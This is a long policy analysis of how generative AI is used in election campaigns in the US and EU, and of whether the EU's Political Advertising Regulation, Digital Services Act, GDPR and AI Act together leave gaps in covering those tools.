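# AI campaign tools and the gaps between political advertising, platform, data protection and AI rules

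## AI campaign tools and the four EU laws that may apply

Political campaigns now use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video, for much of their daily work. Staff use it to draft press releases, make advertisements, answer voters' text messages, sort voters into groups and test slogans on simulated voters. The European Union has no single law on AI in election campaigns, but four laws with wider or different subjects may apply: the Political Advertising Regulation, the Digital Services Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Each applies under its own conditions, such as a payment, the use of personal data or the size of a platform. A tool can fall under only one of these laws, or in principle none. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how often that happens and how much it matters.

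### What campaigns do with AI

Most of the well-documented products are American. The United States held midterm elections in November 2026 with few rules to slow campaigns' use of AI. A New York Times report, covered in The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, found that campaigns used AI in nearly every part of their work, including vetting opponents. Estimates of daily use differ. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones told their trade association that they used AI daily. A survey by the newsletter Anchor Change put daily use among campaign strategists at 87%. The two surveys reached different people, and a newsletter's readers may well be more interested in technology than the trade as a whole, so the lower figures are probably safer to rely on.

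Campaigns most commonly use AI to write text and make images. In Germany's 2025 federal election, the Christian Democrats in North Rhine-Westphalia gave their staff a bot named "Conrad" that helped with press releases and social media posts, according to The Decoder, citing the broadcaster ZDF. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party said they used AI as a writing aid, and the far-right AfD used it to make graphics and some video clips. *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, a study of Facebook and Instagram posts from 37 German parties, counted nearly 1,000 AI images and videos from about 400 accounts in the four weeks before election day. The count relies on an automated detector and manual checks, so it leaves out any AI content that neither the software nor the reviewers recognised.

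French parties did the same a year later. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) is based on what parties posted from their official accounts on five platforms in the two months before the March 2026 municipal elections. It found that AI material was increasingly replacing human-made campaign material, and that most of the AI material carried no label, even where the file contained a hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID. In Hungary, researchers writing for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) described the April 2026 election as a laboratory for manipulation, in which Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) among other methods.

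American candidates have gone furthest with finished advertisements. Deseret News (2026) describes a 40-second clip in which Senator John Cornyn dances with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Ken Paxton, Cornyn's rival in the Texas Republican primary, paid for the clip, which was obviously not real footage. The Georgia Republican Mike Collins ran a less obviously fake ad, in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Axios notes that Ossoff never said this. In December 2024, six German parties promised not to use AI to show opponents saying things they never said, and to label AI images, video and audio. The AfD and the left-wing populist BSW did not sign the pledge.

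Many campaigns can do all of this without a specialised product. In September 2026 the Washington Post counted 39 candidates for the US Congress who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), although OpenAI and other leading companies limit campaign use of their models.

Campaign chatbots, which talk with voters on a candidate's behalf, have existed slightly longer. In December 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that "Ashley", an AI caller, had made thousands of phone calls for Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, adapting each call to the person who answered. Its developers called it the first of its kind in the world. According to the Social Science Research Council, three candidates in the 2024 presidential race offered voters chatbot versions of themselves.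 OpenAI suspended two of these, Dean Phillips's and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, but Kennedy's returned after his campaign switched to another model supplier.

By 2026 the main channel for these tools was the text message. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how a company called Convos trains an AI agent on a candidate's biography, policies and event dates. The agent then sends voters a "starter text" and answers their replies. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose in the first text that an AI agent is writing, but leaves the choice to them. The chief executive of another supplier, Akillion, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) that the company had many clients running for office by July 2026. The bots in NPR's account also record what each voter wants, and the campaign uses the answers to shape its later messages.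 This means the chatbots profile voters as well as talk to them, which matters for data protection law.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, uses AI to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that this was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Campaigns have been slower to adopt AI phone calls. In April 2026, more than two years after Ashley's calls, a Republican operative still described AI agents that persuade voters by phone as a future development.

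Voter scoring estimates how likely each person on a list is to turn out, support the party or give money. Ad targeting uses such estimates, or other personal data, to decide who sees which message. Both practices are older than generative AI, which makes it cheaper to turn loose notes into data and to write a separate message for each small group. In Pennsylvania's 10th congressional district, Alex Bond, 29, told two canvassers at his door that he thought AI was "terrible". He did not know that an AI-powered app would process his remark with hundreds of similar conversations and pass conclusions to the campaign. The Republican Senate committee uses AI to find new small donors.

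How much AI will improve targeting is uncertain. In UCI School of Social Sciences' *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), the scholar Tesler expects AI to help get people to the polls, but only to the extent that it improves microtargeting, which has a mixed record. Tesler's colleague Louis DeSipio sees more promise for amateurs, such as school board candidates who cannot afford consultants.

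A synthetic audience replaces real voters with simulated ones. The company Aaru builds a pool of AI agents meant to resemble the electorate of a given area, and a campaign can poll them about a candidate or show them an advertisement and see how they respond. MiroFish, another platform that simulates people, lets operatives load polling data and news stories and ask how an event might change voters' behaviour. Republicans who have used Aaru told Axios that it models an area's voters well and costs far less than a poll, but Axios does not compare any simulated result with a real one.

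The last kind of tool is the general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which does not belong to the campaign but answers political questions among many others. In KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the consultant Matt Lusty recalls asking ChatGPT in 2024 which candidate he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It named one, and its reasons contained an error. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes candidates who adapt what they publish in the hope that chatbots will recommend them.

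### The four laws

Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller wrote a survey of these laws for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports elections. In *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework* (2025) they count the EU's digital rules among the world's most ambitious attempts to bring technology into line with democratic values, while conceding that even the most advanced member states struggle to apply them. (They add a fifth law, the European Media Freedom Act, which concerns the press and broadcasters.)

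The European Union's Political Advertising Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), protects voters' ability to recognise a political advertisement and learn who is behind it, and gives sellers of advertising one set of rules across the single market. Under the regulation, political advertising means preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or spreading a message by or for a political actor, or one designed to influence a vote or a piece of legislation. One of the regulation's two main triggers is a service normally provided for payment. When a party buys such a service, the advertisement must carry a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned, with a notice giving the sums spent and the source of the money.

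The other trigger is the use of personal data to target online political advertising. This is lawful only if the person supplied the data directly and gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The targeting must also not involve profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. Anyone who targets advertising this way must disclose whether an AI system helped choose the recipients. Only the targeting rules apply to advertising work that an organisation does in-house. The labelling rules do not cover unpaid posts by platform users. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024), the definitions and a ban on discriminating against sponsors from other member states applied from 9 April 2024, and everything else from 10 October 2025.

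The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, protects users of online services and the public from illegal content and other harms that spread through those services. It covers intermediary services, which carry, store or find other people's content, when they are offered to users in the EU. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Larger services have more duties, and the heaviest apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including, as Euronext notes, risks to electoral processes.

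On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot it has treated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission lists the service with 159.1 million monthly users. Its extra duties begin only in January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). These duties fall on the company that runs the service, and a party that only posts on a platform has none under the Digital Services Act.

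The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has protected people's personal data since 25 May 2018. It covers the processing of such data, which includes collecting, storing, combining and analysing information about an identifiable person. It applies regardless of payment or the organisation's size, so it covers a village branch with a spreadsheet of supporters. Political opinions belong to the special categories of data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies. The best-known exception is explicit consent. Campaigns soon encounter this rule because most voter lists are meant to record or guess how people will vote.

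The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, protects health, safety and fundamental rights against harm from AI systems. It covers supplying an AI system on the EU market or using one in the EU, and the duties it imposes depend on the level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and deception. High-risk systems are the next level down, and providers may sell them only if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Point 8(b) of Annex III classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or people's voting behaviour and people are directly exposed to its output. The classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documents.

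Lighter transparency duties apply to many other systems. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and people who use AI in a professional capacity must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The law takes effect in stages, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and most other rules, including those on labelling, on 2 August 2026. Companies whose content generators were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI output in machine-readable form. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027.

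| Law | Trigger | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Advertising Regulation | A political advertising service normally provided for payment; or targeting of online political advertising with personal data | Providers of advertising services, publishers, sponsors; for targeting, data controllers | 10 October 2025 |
| Digital Services Act | Offering an intermediary service in the EU; for the heaviest duties, 45 million monthly users and designation | Platforms, search engines and other intermediaries | 17 February 2024; for ChatGPT's extra duties, January 2027 |
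| GDPR | Processing of personal data | Data controllers and those who process data for them | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act | Supplying or using an AI system; the duties depend on its risk and intended purpose | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | In stages: 2 February 2025 (first bans), 2 August 2026 (most rules), 2 December 2027 (high-risk systems in Annex III) |

### Who holds which role

The laws attach duties to roles whose names overlap, most confusingly "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* entry, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, describes a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, even free of charge. Under the Political Advertising Regulation, a provider of political advertising services could be an agency that designs a campaign's posters or a newspaper that prints them. The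 maker of an image generator is clearly a provider under the AI Act, but it is much less clear whether it also provides political advertising services, because the advertising regulation exempts suppliers of purely ancillary services, which have no direct influence on an advertisement's content or presentation.

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system from the deployer, a person or body that uses the system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Under the Political Advertising Regulation, the sponsor is the person at whose request or on whose behalf somebody prepares or publishes a political advertisement, in practice usually the party or candidate who pays. The publisher is a provider of advertising services that puts the advertisement before the public and is responsible for its label. The data controller, a GDPR role also used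 in the regulation, decides why and how to process personal data.

One campaign can hold several of these roles at once. Suppose a party's staff make a picture with a commercial image generator, and the party pays a social media company to show it to women under 40 in two towns. The party is a deployer, because its staff ran the generator, and a sponsor, because the advertisement appears on its behalf. The social media company is the publisher. The party and the company may also be joint controllers, since the party chose the audience and the company processed the data to find it. The regulation's preamble says that sponsors and service providers would regularly be joint controllers, and that joint control can exist even when only one of them has access to the data. If an agency had made the picture, the agency would be the deployer and the party would still be the sponsor.

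A party's role can also change without anyone noticing. A party that buys a finished chatbot and runs it as sold is a deployer. If it has a chatbot developed and puts it into use under its own name, it also becomes the provider and takes on the provider's longer list of duties. Even a small party office could quickly become a provider by ordering a chatbot with its own logo on it.

### An invented campaign

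The Riverland Party is an invented example that makes it easier to follow the laws from one tool to the next. It is a regional party in an EU member state, with a small paid staff and a few thousand members. It is preparing for a regional election in May 2027, after ChatGPT's extra duties begin and before the AI Act's rules for high-risk election systems apply.

The party subscribes to a text and image generator from a software company that also sells it to estate agents and schools. Staff use it for leaflets, posts and the pictures in paid online advertisements. The party has also put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its programme. A small firm built the chatbot on a larger company's language model, and visitors see it under the party's name.

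The campaign manager has also started using an AI tool to score voters. It combines the membership list, canvassers' notes and petition signers' email addresses to estimate how likely each person is to vote for the party. The manager wants to use the scores to decide who sees the paid advertisements.

Supporters are making AI videos at home and posting them on their own accounts. Nobody pays them or asks them to. Some of the videos are cartoons. One video shows the leader of a rival party promising, in a convincing voice, to close the regional hospital. The leader has never made that promise.

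Some voters in Riverland, who have not opened the party's website or the videos, type their views on housing and farm subsidies into ChatGPT and ask which party to vote for.

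## The Commission's view that the laws fit together, and the critics' reply

The European Commission holds that the four laws fit together because each governs a different part of the same campaign. Its critics, mostly democracy organisations and academics, reply that each law applies too narrowly to cover all the tools campaigns use, so a tool can fall outside several laws at once. Part of the dispute comes from the word "gap", which can mean either a missing rule or one that does not apply until next year. Both leave voters unprotected today, but they call for different remedies.

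### One layer for each law

In the Commission's view, the Political Advertising Regulation governs the advertising service, the Digital Services Act the platform, the GDPR the data and the AI Act the AI product. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for comment in May, the Commission treats the AI Act as a product safety law that addresses "a different layer" from the other laws, namely whether AI systems that people use legitimately are safe and trustworthy. It regards trying to influence voters as a normal part of an election, and says the high-risk rules exist to make the tools for it safe. It leaves manipulation and foreign interference to the Political Advertising Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the European Democracy Shield, a 2025 policy programme.

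Several of these laws can apply to one advertisement, as in the earlier example of the AI picture that a party pays a social media company to show to women under 40 in two towns. Because the party pays, the Political Advertising Regulation requires the company to label the picture and publish who paid and how much. Choosing the audience takes personal data, so the GDPR applies, as does the advertising regulation's requirement for separate consent. If the Commission has designated the company as a very large platform, the company must also include political advertising among the systemic risks it assesses. The maker of the image generator must mark the picture as AI output. From December 2027, according to the draft guidelines, the provider of any AI system built to optimise the delivery of such advertisements will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. None of these duties replaces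 another, and most fall on companies that have more legal staff than the party.

Another advantage of regulating by function is that the rules need not name the technology. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, dates the Commission's proposal to November 2021, a year before ChatGPT opened to the public. The labelling duty still applies to an advertisement that ChatGPT wrote, because it depends on the sale of a service and not on how the text was produced. A law on the campaign software of 2021 would probably have become outdated sooner.

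### The clauses that join the laws

The legislators mostly used recitals, the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble, to describe how the laws connect. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot create a duty on their own.

Under recital 51 of the European Union's Political Advertising Regulation, the Digital Services Act is the general law for all online advertising, and the regulation adds detail, above all on funding. Under recital 46, very large platforms that publish political advertisements should cover them when they assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 113 leaves the Digital Services Act's rules on platforms' liability unchanged and describes the regulation as a complement to data protection law. Under recital 95, the authorities that enforce the advertising rules may have to judge whether an advertisement complies with the GDPR, but they may not depart from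 what a data protection authority has already decided.

Recital 62 of the AI Act, which explains why election-influencing systems should be high-risk, opens with the words "without prejudice" to the Political Advertising Regulation. In EU drafting, this means that neither law displaces the other, so a company that has met the AI Act's requirements must still provide every label and notice the Regulation requires. A footnote to the draft guidelines gives the example of an AI system inside a very large platform's service, which must satisfy the Digital Services Act, the Political Advertising Regulation and the AI Act together. The footnote describes these laws as complementary (misspelled "complimentary").

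The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the fullest defence of the arrangement. It compares the Digital Services Act with other EU laws and calls the Act's relation to the Political Advertising Regulation "a model of coherence and complementarity". The Act already obliges online platforms to label advertisements, and the regulation also requires disclosure of the sums involved, the origin of the money and who ultimately controls the sponsor. Both laws require a way for the public to report suspect advertisements, and one tool can serve for both.

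The officials also describe a fallback for political messages that a platform was not paid to carry. The platform is not the publisher of such a message under the regulation and does not have to label it, but anyone can report it as illegal content, and the platform must then decide on the report. If the platform learns that the message is illegal and leaves it up, it risks losing its protection from liability. It runs this risk only if a careful platform could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, for instance because an authority has already ruled on the same advertisement. Such a ruling may well come too late in the last week of a campaign.

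Bressanelli and Bernardi point out that the laws are also linked through supervision, because data protection authorities oversee both the advertising regulation's targeting rules and the AI Act's high-risk election systems. The same authority could therefore check both the software that picks an audience and the consent to use the data.

The regulation and the draft guidelines both address evasion. Under recital 53 of the regulation, when somebody sets up an artificial contract to avoid the transparency duties, those duties fall on whoever in substance provides the advertising service. Similarly, under the draft guidelines, an AI system that a provider has split into harmless-looking parts is assessed as a whole.

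The European Commission's *Report on application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (DSA)* (2025) concludes in its summary that the Digital Services Act is "highly complementary" to other EU laws, while acknowledging that the rulebook is growing more complex. The complexity leads even specialists to make mistakes. At one point the working document reverses the exemption for platforms, so that a platform would count as an advertising provider when it received no payment, though it states the exemption correctly two pages later. Becker Castellaro and colleagues write that explicit, separate consent lifts the political advertising regulation's ban on targeting people by sensitive data such as political opinions. Explicit consent can have that effect under the GDPR. For online political advertising, however, recital 77 of the regulation rules out the GDPR's exceptions, and Article 18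 requires both consent and the absence of sensitive profiling. A party that followed the study could therefore get consent from everyone it targeted and still break the law.

Almost all the joining clauses coordinate laws that already apply. They settle which rule gives way, which authority defers and which tool can serve two purposes. Apart from the two on evasion, none of them covers an activity that the laws otherwise leave out.

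### Triggers narrower than the tools

The critics first look at when each law applies. The transparency rules of the Political Advertising Regulation exclude in-house work and unpaid posts. According to recital 48, they also exclude messaging services and telephone calls if no political advertising service is involved. Recital 39 lists "computer services" and "graphic, sound or photographic design" among possible ancillary services, so a company that sells writing or image software could plausibly claim the exemption for ancillary services.

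The conditions that trigger the other laws also leave gaps. A party that answers questions on its own website is probably not an intermediary under the Digital Services Act. A program that writes one slogan for the whole electorate need not process personal data, and it can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules if its provider sells it as a general writing aid.

The critics worry about what happens when the payment is removed from the earlier example. If the party puts the same picture on its own social media page, nobody has sold an advertising service, so the label and the notice about money are no longer required. Nobody has chosen an audience either, so the consent rule for targeting does not apply. The platform's general duties on election risks still apply, unless the party moves the picture to its own website. The software company must still mark the picture. The party may not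 have to tell viewers how the picture was made, unless it could pass for a photograph of something real, which would make it a deepfake.

So tools that escape all four laws are rarer than the critics may imply, because the AI Act's transparency duties cover most systems that generate content or talk to people. More often, the stricter rules stop applying together and only a light one remains. Overlapping laws give real protection when one still applies where another does not, but these laws often stop applying for the same reason, since campaigns mostly target the messages they pay to place.

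Intention also links the Political Advertising Regulation and the AI Act. Under the Regulation, a message from anyone other than a political actor counts as political advertising only if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a piece of legislation. Bressanelli and Bernardi explain that both conditions must hold and that the message is judged in advance, not by its effect. The AI Act's test also depends on a system's purpose, and the draft guidelines require that the system be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". Software that sways voters as a side effect can therefore fall outside both laws.

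The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, has made this point since 2024, when it argued that the requirement of "intentionality" made it very difficult to classify any AI application as high-risk for elections. It thought that even the microtargeting of political advertisements hardly fitted the category. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), published in September, is far more positive and finds the scope of the draft guidelines much broader than EPD had expected. The Commission lists the targeting of political advertising as high-risk, whoever uses the system and whether or not it changes votes. It also counts a provider's advertising as evidence of what the system is for.

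EPD still wants three changes to the text on what counts as high-risk. First, it wants the category to include voter analysis when the results feed directly into messages to voters, even though voters never see the analysis. Second, it wants the Commission to state explicitly when a general-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk and which safeguards are enough to exclude it. Third, it wants the category to include recommender systems, which choose what a platform's users see, when somebody has tuned them to promote or suppress electoral content. The draft leaves general recommender systems out of the category, though it acknowledges that they can influence political opinions in practice.

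These requests concern borderline cases, and the critics making them accept much of the core definition. But their acceptance depends on draft guidelines. EPD expected the final version by the end of 2026, and even that will not bind the courts, which have the final say on what "intended" means.

### Chains of responsibility and overlapping supervisors

Academic critics worry more about who is responsible for what an AI system does than about individual definitions. Gillibrand and Ganley (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in European Union Elections*, argue that electoral law assumes a traceable chain in which a party authorises a message and an authority can examine it and hold the party to it. Generative AI weakens this chain because companies keep their systems secret as commercial property, and even the engineers may be unable to explain why a model produced a particular output.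 A campaign can then blame the software for a message that nobody consciously approved. They also fear that when each voter receives a different message, opponents cannot rebut messages they never see.

The argument is strong on explanation but weaker on liability. A party that sends a message through an AI system is still the sender, even if no one can explain the wording, and under the AI Act it is usually the deployer. The opacity does make breaches harder to prove, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model chose voters by their political opinions needs records that the party may not hold.

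Gillibrand and Ganley judge the EU's framework "neither comprehensive nor conclusive", though they credit it as one of the first serious attempts to deal with AI in elections by law. They assess the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and a voluntary code for the 2024 European elections. Most of the Political Advertising Regulation began to apply sixteen months after those elections, so their verdict does not cover how it works with the other three laws.

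Bressanelli and Bernardi examine the opposite problem, showing how overlap between the laws can weaken protection. They agree with the Commission that the advertising regulation, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are "broadly complementary". But a voter who objects to an advertisement on a large platform may be able to complain under two laws, and the Commission's own officials found no mechanism for sorting out the duplication. National authorities supervise the platform's advertising duties while the Commission supervises its systemic risks, and each could reasonably wait for the other to act. The remedies also differ, since the advertising regulation allows a publisher to first try to correct a faulty label, a step that the Digital Services Act's procedure for illegal content does not include.

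Their most telling example is that Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied in full. Many of the duties described above depend on there being a publisher that sells political advertising. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that political advertisements still got past the bans during Hungary's 2026 campaign, before anyone identified them as political. Google had removed seven years of EU political advertisements from its public archive, and in May 2026 the Commission had not yet set up the European repository meant to hold new ones. Bressanelli and Bernardi want the Commission to insist that any political advertisement that gets past a ban still goes into that repository.

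The Digital Services Act partly addresses this. The Commission's election guidelines for very large platforms recommend that any company banning political advertising check whether the ban works. This recommendation is weaker than requiring a label on each advertisement, but it discourages companies from treating a ban as sufficient.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap always concerns a particular protection, such as a voter's chance to learn who paid for a message. The same tool can leave one protection intact and defeat another. A protection can fail in four ways.

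A definition gap exists when no law's wording fits the activity. The most likely example is a system that shifts votes without anyone intending it to. Some definition gaps are deliberate. To protect freedom of expression, the legislators excluded political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so a critic who wants to close that gap has to argue against their reasons rather than treat the exclusion as a mistake.

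A timing gap exists when legislators have adopted a rule that does not apply yet. The Riverland Party's chatbot will talk to voters before the May 2027 election, about seven months before the high-risk rules take effect. Timing gaps close by themselves unless legislators move the date, as they have already done once with these rules. A timing gap can also hide a definition gap, which is worse, because nobody will notice that a rule doesn't cover the tool until the rule applies.

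A responsibility gap is harder to spot. It arises when the law covers an activity and already applies, but nobody involved holds the role that carries the duty. The advertising regulation contains a clear example. Its definition of political advertising expressly includes in-house activities, so a picture that party staff make and put on the party's website can be a political advertisement. The publisher must label it, but a publisher is someone who provides an advertising service, and there is no such person on the party's own website.

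An enforcement gap remains when a rule fits, applies and binds somebody, but no authority acts on a breach. Bressanelli and Bernardi think the advertising regulation's penalties could create such a gap, because they have a maximum but no minimum, and a company might therefore prefer to base itself in a lenient member state. This is a reason to expect weak enforcement, but cases would have to confirm it.

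| Gap | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A reading of all four laws in which each fails on its wording, supported by official guidance, a judgment, or an authority that rejected a complaint as outside its remit | A duty under any of the laws that gives the same protection, or a clause on evasion that reaches the activity |
| Timing | An official starting date later than the election, for a rule that would cover the tool | An earlier date for part of the rule, or an older law that already gives the same protection |
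| Responsibility | A list of everyone involved and the role each holds, with nobody in the role that carries the duty | Someone who provides the service in substance, whatever the contract says |
| Enforcement | A documented breach, a known responsible person, an authority aware of both, and no action in time to matter | Warnings, corrections or fines, or checks that found few breaches |

A lack of fines proves little by itself. It may mean that the authorities are idle, that campaigns comply, or that a case is still running.

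AI Forensics found that most of the AI material French parties posted before the March 2026 local elections carried no label. The AI Act's labelling rules did not apply until that August, so under that law the missing labels point to a timing gap rather than lax enforcement. Repeating the count before an election in 2027 would be a fair test of enforcement.

Becker Castellaro and colleagues present the 2022 Hungarian election and the 2024 Romanian presidential campaign as demonstrations of regulatory and enforcement gaps. Of the four laws, only the GDPR applied during the Hungarian election. By the Romanian campaign the Digital Services Act also applied, but most of the Political Advertising Regulation did not, and the AI Act's first bans were still months away. The Hungarian case can therefore provide some evidence about the enforcement of data protection law, and the Romanian case about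 platform rules as well, but neither election tested the combination of laws that the Commission defends.

The best-documented enforcement gap is in data protection, where the rules have been in force since 2018. Gillibrand and Ganley describe campaigns that obtain voter profiles from data brokers, platforms that infer political leanings from browsing, and consent buried in terms of service. They find that national authorities, including the Irish one, have repeatedly identified such failings but struggled to impose consistent remedies, partly because a platform in one country can reach voters in another. They describe the regulators' work in general terms, without counting cases, and the ruling they cite on brokers concerns Experian in Britain, outside the EU. Becker Castellaro and colleagues similarly complain that companies use consent to get round the GDPR and collect large amounts of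 data from people who do not understand what they have agreed to.

The wording of the rules on online political advertising now covers these points well. The regulation forbids targeting with data from third parties, and recital 79 treats a guess about someone's politics as sensitive even if the guess is wrong. If brokers' profiles are still used to target political advertisements in 2027, a new definition would do little to stop it.

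## The objection that the rules reach too far

Platforms, advertisers and some campaigners object that the Political Advertising Regulation covers too many messages and leaves too much doubt about which ones. They think this leads careful companies to stop selling political advertising and careful associations to stop buying it. EPD and the academic critics, by contrast, think the EU's laws miss too much. Both complaints can be right, because a definition can include a sports club's poster and still exclude much of what a party does with its own software.

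### Two tests for a political message

Max van Drunen, a legal scholar, calls the regulation's definition of political advertising the first in EU law. Under Article 3(2), a message counts only if people would normally pay for it, it comes from in-house work, or it belongs to a contracted advertising campaign. It must also meet one of two tests.

One test depends only on who is behind the message. Any message by, for or on behalf of a political actor counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or purely commercial. The European Union's list of political actors covers parties and the bodies around them, candidates, holders of any elected office, members of governments, organisations that exist solely to campaign in an election or referendum, and anyone who acts for these people and promotes their political aims. A village councillor's paid Christmas greeting in the local paper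 probably counts, even though it contains no appeal for votes. A notice that the councillor's bakery has moved probably does not, because the preamble treats a politician's business activities as commercial.

The other test covers messages from everyone else, including companies, charities and clubs, that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote, legislation or a regulatory process at any level from the EU down to a municipality. Most of the dispute is about this test, because a "regulatory process" can be any public decision that binds people generally, and because commercial advertising can also meet it.

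Article 8 lists seven features to consider, without ranking or weighting them: the message's content, its sponsor, its language, its context (including when it appears), the means used to make and spread it, its target audience and its objective. Suppose a heating company advertises heat pumps in a Riverland newspaper while the regional assembly is debating a subsidy for them. If the advertisement shows only a picture and a price, it is an ordinary commercial one. If the company adds "Tell your assembly member to vote yes", the content and the objective have both changed, and the advertisement is political. If it instead adds only "Warm homes can't wait", in the week of the vote, lawyers could argue either way. A newspaper can take a morning to think about one such case, but the law firm Freshfields expects this kind of balancing to be difficult for sellers, particularly at scale (*The EU's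 Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, 2025).

The free expression concern is about the exemption for opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The speaker's own account of their role is normally decisive, but authorities can consider the context, including whether the speaker is generally active in campaigning and whether the message goes to an indefinite number of people. Both are typical of the people who talk about politics most, so those people could lose the exemption. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because the transparency rules do not cover unpaid posts. An activist who loses the exemption but neither pays nor receives money still does not have to label their posts.

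### What the October 2025 guidelines settled

Article 8 also required the European Commission to write guidance on how to recognise a political advertisement. The Commission's *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) came out on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied in full. Google and Meta had both stopped selling political advertising by then, so the final text came too late to affect their decisions, although they could have read a draft that circulated that summer.

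According to Freshfields' summary, the draft clarified some points, for instance that payment includes benefits in kind such as travel, accommodation or entry to an event. It was less helpful on the central question, because it required a "clear and substantial link" between a message and its potential to influence a vote or a law, a phrase already in the regulation's preamble.

In *A Regulation Without a Market*, published as the rules took effect, EPD welcomed what the final guidelines said about the definition, private opinions and editorial content. But it thought they left influencers and in-house work under-defined, and feared that civil society groups would over-comply as a result. The final text does have sections on influencers' duties and on reducing the burden on small and medium-sized firms, both listed in the contents of the Swedish edition, *Riktlinjer för att stödja genomförandet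 av förordning (EU) 2024/900*. The guidelines are non-binding, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* noted. A company that follows them has a good argument before a national authority but no guarantee in court.

The regulation gives sellers more protection from this doubt than the objection suggests. The sponsor must declare whether an advertisement is political and is responsible for that declaration. The seller must demand a correction only when the declaration is "manifestly erroneous", meaning the error is apparent from the advertisement, the sponsor's identity or the context, without further checks. So a newspaper that accepted the heating company's declaration in the doubtful case would probably be safe. A very large platform may still hesitate, because Freshfields puts the maximum penalty at 6% of annual turnover.

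### Why Google and Meta left

Google suspended political advertising in the EU on 22 September 2025, and Meta did so on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta attributed its decision to "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". It said it could either leave the market or redesign its service into a product that would not work for advertisers or users, with no assurance that regulators would accept it. Politicians could still post without paying.

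The only example Meta gives of an unworkable rule is the restriction on using personal data to target and deliver advertisements, which it calls another threat to personalised advertising. It says nothing specific about the definition of political advertising. If targeting was the real obstacle, rewriting the definition in Article 3 would not have kept Meta in the market. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, makes a version of the objection that better fits Meta's complaint. It thinks the law "over-stretched" by adding targeting rules to what should have been a law on transparency and advertiser verification, and that the platforms would probably have stayed under a narrower one.

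Doubt about the definition also mattered, according to Sifaoui's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (2025). Sifaoui, who works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in platforms' terms, traces the platforms' complaints about ambiguity and compliance costs to the way their advertising systems work. Automated auctions and predictive models determine who sees an advertisement, and the companies did not build them to keep records a regulator could audit. Once classifying an advertisement becomes a legal duty, a company that mislabels one risks legal consequences as well as bad publicity.

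Others think the exit was a business choice. The regulation still allows untargeted political advertising if it carries the required labels, so Meta could have sold that. Its view that nobody would want such a product is a commercial judgement. EPD has asked the platforms to reconsider and to offer political advertisements that do not depend on tracking and profiling.

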